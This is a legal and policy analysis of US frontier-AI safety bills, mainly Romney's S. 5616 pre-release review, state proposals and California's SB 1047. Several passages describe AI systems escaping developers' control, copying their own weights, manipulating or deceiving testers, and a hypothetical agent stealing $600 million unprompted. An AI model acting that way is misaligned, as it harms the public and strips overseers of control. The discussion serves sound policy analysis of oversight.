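Supporters of a testing institute could reasonably say that a ban needs a passing score, and that nobody in 2024 knew where to set one. Judging by the studies of biological uplift, an official who had seen only the written virology scores, or only the laboratory trial, could easily have banned a harmless model or approved a dangerous one. An institute that spends several years comparing such tests improves any later rule. It costs little, and Congress can abolish it if it proves useless.

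Outright refusal of voluntary tests has been less of a problem than critics feared. They argue that developers can refuse, and that the developer with the most to hide has the most reason to do so. So far the leading American companies have mostly chosen to cooperate. Five of them have agreements with CAISI, although Meta is not among those named. CAISI can also test a model without the company's cooperation once the weights are published. In September 2025 it released an evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which the Chinese company lets anyone download.

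If CAISI finds before release that a model gives serious help with a weapon, it can warn the developer and other officials, but it has no power of its own to delay the release. Because a company that feels badly treated can end its cooperation on later models, CAISI's testers have an incentive to be tactful.

The argument for measuring first also justifies only delaying binding rules, but neither institute bill required anyone to recommend such rules once the tests were good enough. S. 2938 would do so through its plan for permanent oversight. H.R. 9497 would even have barred using what the centre learned from a developer to justify restricting that developer. Congress could have kept the institute's voluntary research and made tests compulsory for the few most capable models. Senator Romney's bill of December 2024 would have created a power to block a release, with the institute only advising.

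## The Romney bill: federal review before release

Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, wanted the government to be able to block the release of models that could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction or carry out a cyberattack. Neither of the institute bills would have allowed this. In April 2024 he and three other senators proposed a federal licence for releasing such models. In December he introduced a weaker version as a bill, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (S. 5616), under which a developer could release a model unless an official prohibited it.

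### The framework of April 2024

Romney wrote the framework with Jack Reed, Jerry Moran (a Kansas Republican) and Angus King (a Maine independent). On 16 April they sent it, with a letter, to Chuck Schumer and three other senators leading the Senate's work on AI (Office of Senator Jack Reed, 2024). The framework covered only biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons. The senators conceded that a dedicated person could already find much of the dangerous information online, but they worried about a single tool that would gather it for non-experts. They cited RAND's first report on AI and biological attacks, from 2023, but not the reassuring results RAND published in January 2024.

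Companies that sold or rented out large amounts of computing hardware would have had to verify their customers' identities and report large deals. Developers would have had to notify an oversight body before starting a training run, build in safeguards against the four risks and protect the model from theft. They would also have needed a licence before release, granted solely on whether the safeguards were sufficient.

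The licences would have come in tiers. A low-risk model might get a licence for open-weight release, while a riskier model might get one only for vetted customers or limited public use. This was one of the framework's better ideas, because an official who can only approve or refuse will sometimes have to choose between banning a useful model and letting anyone download a dangerous one.

The senators offered four options for the oversight body:

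- a committee of several agencies, like the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases of American companies for threats to national security;
- the Commerce Department, which includes NIST and the Bureau of Industry and Security, the office that runs export controls;
- the Energy Department, which oversees the national laboratories and has long handled nuclear secrets;
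- a new agency, because the risks of frontier models don't fit neatly into any existing agency's job.

Each option had a drawback. The Commerce Department also promotes American business, so it might have hesitated to ban an American product. The Energy Department had little experience regulating software companies, and a new agency would have taken longer to set up.

The senators asked for comments by 17 May (Office of Senator Jack Reed, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that thinks smarter-than-human AI could threaten humanity's existence, replied with *Romney Framework comments* (2024). MIRI called the framework an excellent first step but objected that it covered only misuse. It wanted tests for harmful things a model might do by itself, such as copying its own weights to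 another computer or manipulating the people in charge of it. Because such a model could do harm before release, MIRI wanted the tests to begin during training. It also asked for compulsory external audits.

### Which models the bill covered

The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) combines the first two options for oversight. Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, joined the four senators in sponsoring it. The bill would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, led by a Senate-confirmed under secretary with national security experience. Eight agencies, including the National Security Agency, would each have lent the office at least one employee for a year or more. The office could also have hired up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules. The bill authorised $50 million, but Congress would still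 have had to provide the money in a spending bill.

A model was covered if it met three conditions:

- its training used more than 10^26 operations;
- it was general-purpose, or its developer designed it to produce outputs relating to biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities;
- users in the United States could access it.

Specialised biology models could meet the second condition, but the bill would have covered only those trained with more than 10^26 operations. It left out the lower threshold for biology models in Biden's order, so it would have missed the smaller ones.

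Read literally, the third condition might let a model escape pre-deployment review, because an unreleased model is not yet accessible to the public in the United States. A court would probably have read the condition to include any model that a developer planned to offer to Americans, since much of the bill would otherwise have no effect, but the drafters should have written that explicitly.

The definition of a developer creates a different problem because it includes anyone who fine-tunes a covered model. A start-up that adapted a large open-weight model for customer service would have had the same duties as the company that spent heavily to train it. The sponsors wanted to avoid keeping new companies out of the market, and an exemption for minor changes would have helped.

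The threshold would also have aged quickly. MIRI estimated that the compute needed for a given level of ability halves about every eight months. At that rate it halves three times in two years:

10^26 ÷ 2^3 = 1.25 × 10^25 operations

A developer could then have used an eighth of the compute to match a model that was just over the threshold at the start, and the bill would not have covered the new model. MIRI wanted the regulator itself to be able to change the threshold. S. 5616 would instead have had the Commerce Secretary send Congress any recommended changes at least every two years, and Congress would apparently have had to pass a new law to adopt them.

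### The review step by step

The office would have had a year from enactment to write its testing standards and regulations. After that, a developer would have gone through these steps:

1. During training, it follows the office's standards for red-teaming and other ways of reducing CBRN and cyber risks. It also follows standards from the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) for keeping the weights safe, and reports on both.
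2. Before release, it runs an evaluation that the office has designed.
3. It notifies the office in writing and sends the results.
4. The under secretary may open a review but doesn't have to. A review must end within 90 days of the office accepting the notice. Reviewers assess the results with a standard scoring guide and can demand more material.
5. If the model still poses "insufficiently mitigated" CBRN or cyber risks to national security, the under secretary may prohibit its deployment. The developer receives an explanation.
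6. The developer can request another review, which the office must finish within 90 days, or appeal to the Commerce Secretary, who has 90 days to decide.

The Office of Senator Maggie Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* accurately calls the evaluation a "take-home test". Officials would write the test and judge the results, but the developer would run it unsupervised. MIRI had warned against letting AI companies grade their own homework. Having officials judge the results partly meets that objection, but a developer that made little effort to draw out its model's dangerous abilities would still have been able to send reassuring results. The reviewing office could have asked for extra material, perhaps including access to the model, but the bill gives it no explicit power to run its own tests.

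S. 5616 improved on the Blumenthal–Hawley framework because bad test results could have led to a ban. Congress would have received the scoring guide within a year of enactment. The bill sets no passing mark, so the office would have had to make the most difficult decision, which was where to set one.

A developer that lost two reviews and then an appeal could have waited 280 days, allowing five days for the office to announce each review's result:

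90 + 5 + 90 + 5 + 90 = 280 days

That leaves out the time needed to prepare each request. The office could also have delayed the start, because the time limit runs from when it accepts the notice and the bill sets no deadline for accepting it. But the under secretary may prohibit deployment only after notifying the developer within five days of the end of a review, so a ban announced later than that would apparently have been invalid.

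Anyone who broke the act or its regulations could have been fined up to $1 million a day. Knowingly deploying a prohibited model would have carried up to ten years in prison. The prison term would have applied only after a ban, so a developer that skipped the evaluation and never notified the office would have risked only the fine. That would have given an unscrupulous developer a reason to avoid the review, although the Attorney General could have gone to court to enforce the requirements.

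### Baseline risk

The evaluation would have measured how much a model raised CBRN and cyber risks above "baseline risk". The bill defines baseline risk as a measure of a person's ability to create a CBRN or cyber threat "without access to a covered frontier artificial intelligence model".

The bill's baseline excludes every covered model, including those already on the market, but could include smaller models. Suppose 8% of untrained people can complete a dangerous laboratory task with a search engine and a small model, 20% can do it with any of several covered models on sale, and 21% with a new one. The bill's comparison gives an increase of 13 percentage points (21 − 8), although releasing the new model would raise the share of people who can do the task by only 1 point (21 − 20).

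There is a good argument for counting it this way. If each developer could compare its model with the last one released, a series of small increases could add up to a large one without any model failing. But the same rule could lead officials to ban a model when the ban would protect almost nobody, because customers could use a competitor's.

The definition also doesn't specify who the "person" is, and an expert virologist and a first-year student start from very different baselines. A quick test wouldn't be enough, because the evaluation assesses a model's outputs while the baseline measures what people can do. Comparing them properly takes a trial with people, like the three-month laboratory trial in 2025. The office could have measured the baseline once and used cheaper tests instead of repeated trials, but it would first have had to show that those tests predicted what people could achieve.

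### Releasing a model during the 90 days

The bill does not clearly prevent a developer from releasing a model the day after submitting its evaluation results. By then the developer would have met its duties to run the evaluation and notify the office. The ban on deployment covers only a model that the under secretary "has" prohibited, and the 90-day limit applies to the office, not the developer. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce* reported that developers would have to give the office a 90-day window, which is probably what the sponsors intended.

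The Commerce Secretary could have closed this gap by regulation, because the bill allows rules on timelines for developers' duties. But the bill uses the word "may" and so does not require these rules, which means a Secretary who disliked the law could have left the gap open.

Review before release matters more when a company publishes a model's weights than when it offers the model over the internet, because it can withdraw online access if officials object but can't withdraw the weights. The sponsors compared their review to that of CFIUS, the federal committee that reviews foreign investment in US companies. However, the president can order a foreign buyer to sell a company it has already bought, and there is no equivalent for a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

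The sponsors also promised a "presumption of approval". The bill doesn't contain those words, but it has a similar effect if the office does nothing, because the developer can then proceed. Once a review begins, no rule requires the under secretary to resolve doubts in the developer's favor.

### Internal use and loss of control

The bill defines deployment as giving access to a model "outside the custody of the developer". A company could therefore have used an unreleased model to write its own software or design the next model without running the evaluation. The red-teaming and cybersecurity standards would have applied earlier, but they covered only chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks and the protection of weights and other sensitive information.

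This omission looks more serious now than it did in 2024. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes concern in Congress in October 2026 about AI agents that had escaped their developers' control. That month Senator Cantwell published a framework that lists agents escaping from secure testing environments as a catastrophic risk, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. A review that starts when a company wants to release a model comes too late to prevent an escape during testing.

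Under S. 5616, the under secretary "may not require" the evaluation to test for anything except CBRN and cyber risks. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supported the bill, presented it as broader than that. MacKenzie wrote in *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks* that it would guard against both misuse and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend.

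The two concerns overlap in cyberattacks, but a test of whether a model can break into a computer network doesn't show whether it would do so without being told to, or whether it would hide the ability from testers. The bill's definition of red-teaming mentions "undesirable system behaviors", but only in connection with CBRN or cyber risks. The office would also have studied new and unforeseen risks every two years, with no power to act on what it found.

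The narrow list would have stopped the office from blocking a model over its politics or its errors about current events, which probably made the bill easier for Republicans to support. The senators could have added loss of control to the list and kept that protection.

### Checks on buyers of chips and computing time

S. 5616 would also have required companies to identify foreign customers who buy or rent advanced computing hardware. These "know-your-customer" rules, similar to those in banking, would have applied to cloud companies and to sellers of certain export-controlled chips and computers. The office's standards would have had to cover collecting the customer's name, internet address and ultimate ownership, and the place where the customer would use the product. Companies would have kept these records and reported customers or deals that might threaten national security.

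Monitoring sales and rentals of computing hardware makes sense because training a frontier model takes so much hardware that a handful of suppliers can see most attempts, and a foreign developer that can't legally buy the chips may try to rent them. The bill would also have required owners of data centres capable of 10^20 operations per second to report their names and the sites' locations, but not what was being trained there.

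The bill's cloud rules were too broad. The framework had aimed at large amounts of computing, but the bill set no minimum, so a student abroad who rented a small server for a website would have had to identify herself. The definition of a foreign customer was also easy to avoid, because any company organised under American law counted as American, whoever owned it. A foreign developer might have rented computers through an American subsidiary without any check.

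Privacy is a reasonable objection to these checks. A cloud company can't tell which customers are foreign without checking many of its American ones, and a database of who rents computers, and from where, would be valuable to hackers and intrusive if governments used it. Defenders could reply that banks already collect more sensitive details and that the bill required privacy protections, though it left the office to write them. Limiting the checks to customers who rented enough hardware to train a large model would have answered most of the objection with little loss of security.

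### Support and objections

The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024) claims that the bill would buy "a great deal of security at little or no cost to innovation". The cost of compliance could plausibly be small for a company that can afford frontier training runs, but a 280-day wait could have been ruinous in a market where competitors release new models every few months.

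Before the bill appeared, Chris Padilla, IBM's vice president for government affairs, repeated that the company preferred liability to licensing, according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024). He also argued that many outside developers examining an open model would find dangers that a single company might miss. This is a good argument for openness when the flaws are ordinary, but a weaker one when the dangers cannot be undone after a model is published. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official at the Center for a New American Security, argued that regulation would almost certainly come too late if it waited for concrete harm.

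IBM had also asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that use-based rules can be as burdensome as rules on models, and are often more so.

The power to prohibit a release could also have been challenged in court. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) supports restricting dangerous models but says an approval system could be challenged under the First Amendment and administrative law. The bill's written explanations and appeals would have helped against a claim that officials had acted arbitrarily, but not against the First Amendment objection that blocking a release is a prior restraint.

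### Too late to pass

Romney introduced the bill on 19 December 2024, 15 days before the Congress ended. The Commerce Committee received it that day, and AIP's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* lists no action after the introduction. The Senate had no time for a hearing or a committee vote, and a bill that would create a new regulator and new crimes was unlikely to pass without debate.

Romney told Roll Call in June that his proposal was unlikely to pass that year "because we move as slow as molasses", particularly before an election. In December he described the bill as a starting point for Congress and the incoming Trump administration. But he retired from the Senate on the day the bill lapsed, so its main advocate was gone when it had to be reintroduced. Trump was also promising fewer rules for AI.

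### Similar proposals in 2026

Trump revived the idea of government access before release in his executive order of June 2026. Ropes & Gray (2026) call it his administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before deployment. Unlike Romney's bill, the order selects models by their cyber abilities rather than their training compute (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). It also expressly rules out using its voluntary framework for compulsory licensing.

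The government could still stop a model. CNA reports that it forced Anthropic that month to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. S. 5616 would at least have given a company in that position a written explanation, a second review and an appeal with deadlines.

The closest successor is the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced on 10 November 2026. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a compulsory review by the National Security Agency, which would get access to the model. Developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before deploying a model, but could proceed if the government missed its deadline. These provisions address two weaknesses of S. 5616, the take-home test and the uncertainty about whether developers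 could release a model during a review. The bill would also require another review after substantial changes to a model.

Anthropic has promoted a different draft, which would leave the decision to a federal judge. The Commerce Department could ask the judge to suspend a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. A judge would protect better against political interference than an appeal to the Commerce Secretary, the under secretary's superior, as in Romney's bill. But the risk from a biological weapon would be hard to prove "imminent" if someone might take a year to build it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill.

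| | S. 5616 | Trump's order of June 2026 | American AI Security Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Developer, using the government's test | Government, if the developer agrees | National Security Agency | Developer and independent evaluators |
| Time allowed | 90 days for a review | Up to 30 days of early access | 30 days, plus a possible 30 more | Evaluators report an imminent danger within 72 hours |
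| Who can stop a release | Under secretary | Nobody under the order | Government, through the agency's recommendations | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Dangers covered | CBRN and cyber | Cyber | Cyber, chemical, biological and radiological | Biological weapons, cyberattacks and escape from control |

These similarities don't prove that anyone copied Romney, since several groups were looking for a way to stop a dangerous release and some could have arrived at a short government review independently. The customer checks have a less direct parallel in export controls. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the Commerce Department issued an interim rule that month to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through overseas data centres.

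The Congress that meets in January 2027 is more likely to create a power to block releases, after Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections. Cantwell, who wants independent audits before release, could chair the Commerce Committee again. Any new law may also take some powers away from the states. The Senate draft that would let the government block unsafe models would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), and Anthropic's draft would override some of them. Lau and colleagues describe a revised FRONTIER Act that would displace only state laws less strict than the federal one.

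## State bills on licences, proof of safety and high-risk decisions

Apart from SB 1047, the state proposals of 2023 and 2024 ranged from a licensing system with prison terms to a requirement that one California office study threats. The strictest bills, in New York, Hawaii and Vermont, never got out of committee. Colorado and California passed laws in 2024, but neither law stopped a developer from releasing a model that could help with weapons or cyberattacks or might act outside human control.

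### New York's licences and forbidden systems

Assembly Member Clyde Vanel introduced A8195, a 21-page bill, on 27 October 2023, seven weeks after Blumenthal and Hawley published their one-page licensing plan. His bill, the New York State Assembly's *Advanced artificial intelligence licensing act* (2023), covers software that autonomously does things that traditionally required human intelligence. It classes such software as "high-risk" if it can significantly harm people's liberty, finances, privacy, bodies or emotions, or has significant implications for government, infrastructure or the environment. Ten kinds of system always count as high-risk, including those that influence healthcare, steer vehicles, profile people for advertising, affect credit scores or assist decisions in any government agency.

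The bill would have covered a frontier model with dangerous abilities, but also a small program that helps a town clerk sort applications. It has no compute threshold and no exemption for small developers.

Anyone operating a high-risk system in the state would have needed a licence from the secretary of state. Developers of autonomous weapons would have needed one before starting work. The secretary could refuse an applicant whose "ethics, experience, character and general fitness" did not inspire the community's confidence, which is close to the test New York applies to lenders. This test applies to the company, and apart from a list of forbidden systems, the bill sets no standard that a model must meet to get a licence. An advisory council of state officials and four people from the AI industry would have commented on applications, with no seat reserved for an independent scientist.

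After granting a licence, the secretary would have examined the system's source code and results from time to time and could have ordered changes. Source code reveals little about a language model's abilities, which depend mostly on its weights, and the bill never mentions weights. This omission also makes the bill's effect on open-weight models unclear. It would have been a felony, punishable by up to four years in prison, to wilfully let high-risk source code spread so widely that nobody could control its use, unless the secretary had authorised it. A prosecutor might have argued that weights count as source code, although programmers don't write them.

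The bill treats a platform that hosts public code as the operator. A site such as GitHub would have needed an ethics board of at least five outsiders for the high-risk systems it hosted. Each year the board would have had to report on every possible use of each system, however unlikely.

A change big enough to count as a new version would have gone back to the secretary for up to 180 business days (36 weeks), with a possible extension of 180 days. An upgrade could therefore have been held up for about 14 months, longer than frontier developers usually wait between models.

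The bill would have banned five kinds of system outright, even if the forbidden function was not the main one:

- systems that use subliminal techniques, or exploit a group's vulnerabilities, in ways likely to cause harm;
- systems that inflict physical or emotional harm without a valid law-enforcement or self-defence reason;
- systems that predict what a person will do and act on the prediction in ways that damage the person's interests without legal justification;
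- systems that obtain or spread sensitive data in breach of privacy, security or hacking laws;
- autonomous weapons without meaningful human supervision or control.

The second item, read literally, could cover a chatbot whose answers upset someone. Under the last item, a person has meaningful control of a weapon if they are able to intervene or override it, a weaker standard than in Markey's nuclear bill, which required people to control the choice of targets. Knowingly operating a forbidden system would have been a felony carrying up to seven years in prison. The secretary could have ordered a developer to stop work on one, and the attorney general could have sued at the department's request. But the secretary could also have authorised forbidden systems for the state's own use, after a public hearing.

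The bill had no Senate version, according to the New York State Assembly's *A08195 Summary*. Plural Policy's *Relates to enacting the "advanced artificial intelligence licensing act"* (2023) shows that the bill went to the Assembly's science and technology committee in October 2023 and again in January 2024, without a vote. Its successor, A3356, was in the same committee in January 2026, according to LegiList's *A 3356*.

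### Hawaii's proof of safety

The Hawaii Senate's SB 2572, *Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is much shorter and potentially stricter. Senator Mike Gabbard introduced it in January 2024, and it cites the 2023 open letters on the risks of AI. Its main rule, a single sentence, bars anyone from deploying an AI product in Hawaii without submitting "affirmative proof establishing the product's safety" to a new state office. It uses the federal definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. The attorney general or the head of the state's consumer protection office could have sued violators. The bill leaves the size of the fine blank but makes each day of a violation a separate offence.

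A regulator usually has to show that a product is dangerous before restricting it. Under what it calls the precautionary principle, Gabbard's bill would have required the developer to prove that the product was safe, with a higher burden of proof for riskier products. The principle as the bill defines it also requires regulation of any substantial possible risk, "even if the supporting evidence is speculative".

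#### What could count as proof

The bill does not define "safe" or list acceptable evidence. A company could measure how often its spam filter hides legitimate messages and argue that the harm is small. The developer of a weak chatbot could show that older, widely used chatbots can already do everything it can. Neither argument would work for a frontier model, whose developer would have to show that it lacks dangerous abilities or that its safeguards reliably stop people from using them.

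Testing can support such a claim only up to a point. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer with probability p each time someone asks for one. The chance of seeing no dangerous answer in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this at 5% gives the largest p that the tests leave reasonably open:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the chance of a dangerous answer could still be about one in a thousand, so the model might give 100 dangerous answers to 100,000 similar requests. Even this estimate assumes that the tests resemble what attackers would try.

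Critics call a rule that requires proof of safety a ban because, if "safe" means that no serious risk remains, no frontier developer could prove that its model is safe. Under a strict reading of SB 2572, Anthropic would have had to prove that the extra protections on Claude Opus 4 would hold before offering the model in Hawaii.

American law already makes drug companies prove that a new drug is safe and effective, which supporters could cite as a precedent. A drug counts as safe if its benefits outweigh its risks for a stated use, and trials can measure both, but a general-purpose model has no stated use. When two Senate committees heard the bill on 15 February 2024, Hawaii's attorney general suggested a similar balance, in which "safe" would depend on the level of risk, the level of harm and the potential benefits. She also wanted to delete the higher burden for riskier products because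 the bill gave no way to define it. These changes would have made the rule workable, though officials would still have had to decide how much risk to accept.

It is also unclear whether the bill required anyone's approval. The main rule is headed "prior written approval required", but its text requires only that a company submit proof. A company could have submitted weak evidence and gone ahead, leaving the state to argue in court that the company had not proved anything. The attorney general recommended that the bill explicitly require approval.

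#### The hearing

Most of the opposition was about the bill's breadth. Murdock (2024), the state's chief information officer, warned in *Senate Bill 2572 Relating to Artificial Intelligence* that the rule could stop low-risk uses that had been around for decades. He pointed out that AI was already in phones, cars and household appliances, and that the state could not find enough experts to staff the office. TechNet, a lobby group for technology executives, gave product recommendations and spam filters as examples of what the bill would cover. The commerce department, which was supposed to house the new office, said it lacked the expertise and suggested Murdock's agency instead.

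A narrower definition would have met many of these objections. Murdock proposed covering only generative AI and artificial general intelligence. He also wanted strict liability for anyone who distributes an AI product that causes harm, which would have seriously burdened developers without requiring anyone to prove safety in advance.

Both committees deferred the bill on the day of the hearing, according to Plural Policy's *SB 2572* (2024), and it went no further. The House had already replaced the proof-of-safety rule in its own version with a working group on AI policy, which remains in the Hawaii House of Representatives' *Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The proof-of-safety idea returned in January 2026 as SB 2923, according to LegiPlex's *Relating To Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

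### Vermont's "inherently dangerous" systems

Vermont's H.711 would have set oversight and liability standards for developers and deployers of "inherently dangerous" AI systems. Courts have long used similar language for things such as explosives and poisons, whose makers can owe a duty of care even to strangers. If the bill covered only deployers, a company that builds a model might leave responsibility to the business that uses it.

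Monique Priestley and eleven other representatives sponsored the bill. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to creating oversight and liability standards* (2024) shows that the bill went to the House commerce committee on 9 January 2024 and lists no meeting on it. A 2025 version, H.341, replaced "liability" with "safety" in its title and died in the same committee, according to LegiScan's *An act relating to creating oversight and safety standards* (2025).

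The next year, the Vermont General Assembly's H.792, *An act relating to liability standards for developers and deployers* (2026), returned to liability. It describes AI systems as products that move decisions and responsibility from people to software and whose capabilities can make them inherently dangerous. Calling software a product could help injured people sue, because they do not always have to prove that the maker of a defective product was careless.

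### Colorado's law on discrimination

Colorado and California passed bills that did not require legislators to judge how dangerous a frontier model was. Colorado's dealt with discrimination, which legislators and courts had handled for decades, and California's required only study.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) regulates "high-risk" AI systems, which it defines as those that make, or are a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", such as whether someone gets a job or a loan. The definition does not consider whether a system could help make weapons or escape human control. A simple program for ranking job applicants could therefore be high-risk, while a model able to help design a pathogen would not be, unless someone also used it for such decisions.

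The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect consumers from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. A court would have presumed that a deployer had taken reasonable care if, among other steps, it ran a risk-management programme, assessed the system's impact, reviewed the system every year, and let people correct their data and appeal against unfavourable decisions. Developers would have had a similar presumption if they disclosed certain information. Only the attorney general could have enforced the law, and could have tried to rebut the presumption. A company that took the required steps would therefore have had an advantage in court, whereas in Hawaii it would still have had to prove safety.

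The bill was introduced on 10 April 2024. It passed the Senate by 23 votes to 11 and the House by 41 to 22, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 17 May. But he urged legislators to "significantly improve" the law before it took effect in February 2026, according to the National Law Review.

Colorado lawmakers struggled to agree on how to revise the state's 2024 AI act. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) describes a failed attempt in the regular session of 2025 and a special session that only postponed the act's start to June 2026. In April 2026 a federal court stayed enforcement during a constitutional challenge involving Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing For No Longer Exists* (2026). On 14 May Governor Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed and replaced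 the 2024 act before it took effect.

The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions. It drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments but keeps requirements on disclosure and record-keeping, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* reports that the law also limits a developer's liability to uses the developer intended, marketed or agreed to by contract. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The original bill had passed partly because its subject was familiar, but the governor and the Trump administration still objected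 to the duties it imposed.

### California's study of infrastructure threats

Governor Newsom signed SB 896, the California Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act* (2024), on 29 September 2024, the day he vetoed SB 1047. The bill, by State Senator Bill Dodd, addresses catastrophic harm, but most of its duties fall on the state government and none on AI developers. It requires the Office of Emergency Services to analyse threats that generative AI poses to critical infrastructure, "including those that could lead to mass casualty events". The governor receives the analysis, with recommendations if appropriate, and legislators receive a high-level summary every year. The act also requires state agencies to tell people when AI has generated a message to them about government services.

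Much of this work had started under an executive order that Newsom issued in September 2023. In *SB 896 Signing Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that the emergency office was already studying risks to energy infrastructure with frontier model companies and had brought power providers together to share information on threats. He directed the office to study water next, and communications soon after. The act therefore added little new work, but a later governor can't cancel the study just by withdrawing the order.

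SB 896 is more useful than the federal biosecurity bill S. 2399 in that it guarantees legislators a regular report. But the emergency office is required to carry out the analysis only "as appropriate", and the act doesn't let it demand a model or a developer's test results. If the office concluded that a model could help someone attack a water system, it could recommend action to the governor, but the act would not let it delay the model's release.

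## What California's SB 1047 required

SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have made it unlawful to release a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Developers would have tested their own models and made the first judgment about the risk. They would not have needed an official's approval before release, but the attorney general could have sued them. The Assembly passed the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), on 28 August 2024, and the Senate passed it the next day. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on the same day he signed the infrastructure study.

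### Which models the bill covered

A newly trained model was a covered model under SB 1047 only if it met both of these conditions:

- its training used more than 10^26 operations;
- that computing cost more than $100 million, at the average market price of cloud computing when training began.

A fine-tuned version of a covered model became a covered model in its own right if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Whoever did the fine-tuning took on a developer's duties only if it met both conditions. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Legislature Passes Bills Regulating AI* (2024), the bill's thresholds probably excluded the large models of the time but would cover the next generation.

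Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, explains the $100 million condition as a way to leave out small companies. It also affects how the bill would have aged. The two conditions coincide when 10^18 operations cost one dollar:

$100 million ÷ 10^26 operations = $1 per 10^18 operations

If the price fell to 50 cents, 10^26 operations would cost only $50 million, and a developer could use twice as many before reaching $100 million. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency could have changed the numbers of operations but not the dollar amounts, which would only have risen with inflation. In his *Guide to SB 1047*, Mowshowitz expected that the dollar amounts would soon determine which models were covered. The agency could then have removed models from the bill's scope by raising the numbers of operations, but could not have added any by lowering them. A developer that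 found a way to match a covered model for $80 million would have had no duties under the bill for the new model.

Developers would have estimated their own training costs, and Winston & Strawn's *Navigating California's SB 1047* (2024) suggests that this might raise concerns about transparency. But the estimate had to be reasonable and use market prices, so a company with a private discount could not have avoided the bill's requirements by reporting the lower price it paid.

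The bill was less clear about further training of a smaller model. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) concludes that fine-tuning apparently would not have counted towards the threshold if the starting model was not already covered. On that reading, a developer could have stopped just short of 10^26 operations and called the rest fine-tuning. But the bill defines fine-tuning as adjusting a model that is already covered, or a derivative of one, so a court could have treated extra training of any other model as ordinary training and added it to the total.

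### Critical harm

Most of the duties depend on the term "critical harm". A covered model, or a derivative of one, must have caused the harm or "materially enabled" it, and the harm must belong to one of four branches:

1. mass casualties from the creation or use of a CBRN weapon;
2. mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carries out the attacks or gives precise instructions for them;
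3. mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it;
4. other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The bill doesn't define "mass casualties", so a court would have had to decide how many deaths or injuries were enough.

The third branch deals with loss of control. Suppose a company tells an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, to raise money, and the agent takes $600 million from strangers' bank accounts, though nobody asked it to steal. The branch would have applied if people were supervising the agent only loosely, because the agent caused a loss of property and a person who did the same would be guilty of theft. The act had to correspond to a crime in California's Penal Code that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence.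 Because the test was whether the conduct would be a crime "if committed by a human", a court would not have had to decide whether software can intend anything, but it would still have had to decide what state of mind to give the imaginary human.

The second branch would apply whether a criminal had directed the cyberattack or the model had acted unprompted.

An agent that only deceived its testers, or copied itself to another computer and did nothing more, would not have caused a critical harm.

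#### What did not count

The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find in public sources other than a covered model or its derivatives. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sponsor of the bill, explained that because of the words "ordinary person", the exclusion would not apply to a model that expertly combined obscure virology papers into a method for making and releasing a bioweapon, even if every paper was public. The exclusion also covered only information, so it would not have helped the developer of a model that carried out an attack itself.

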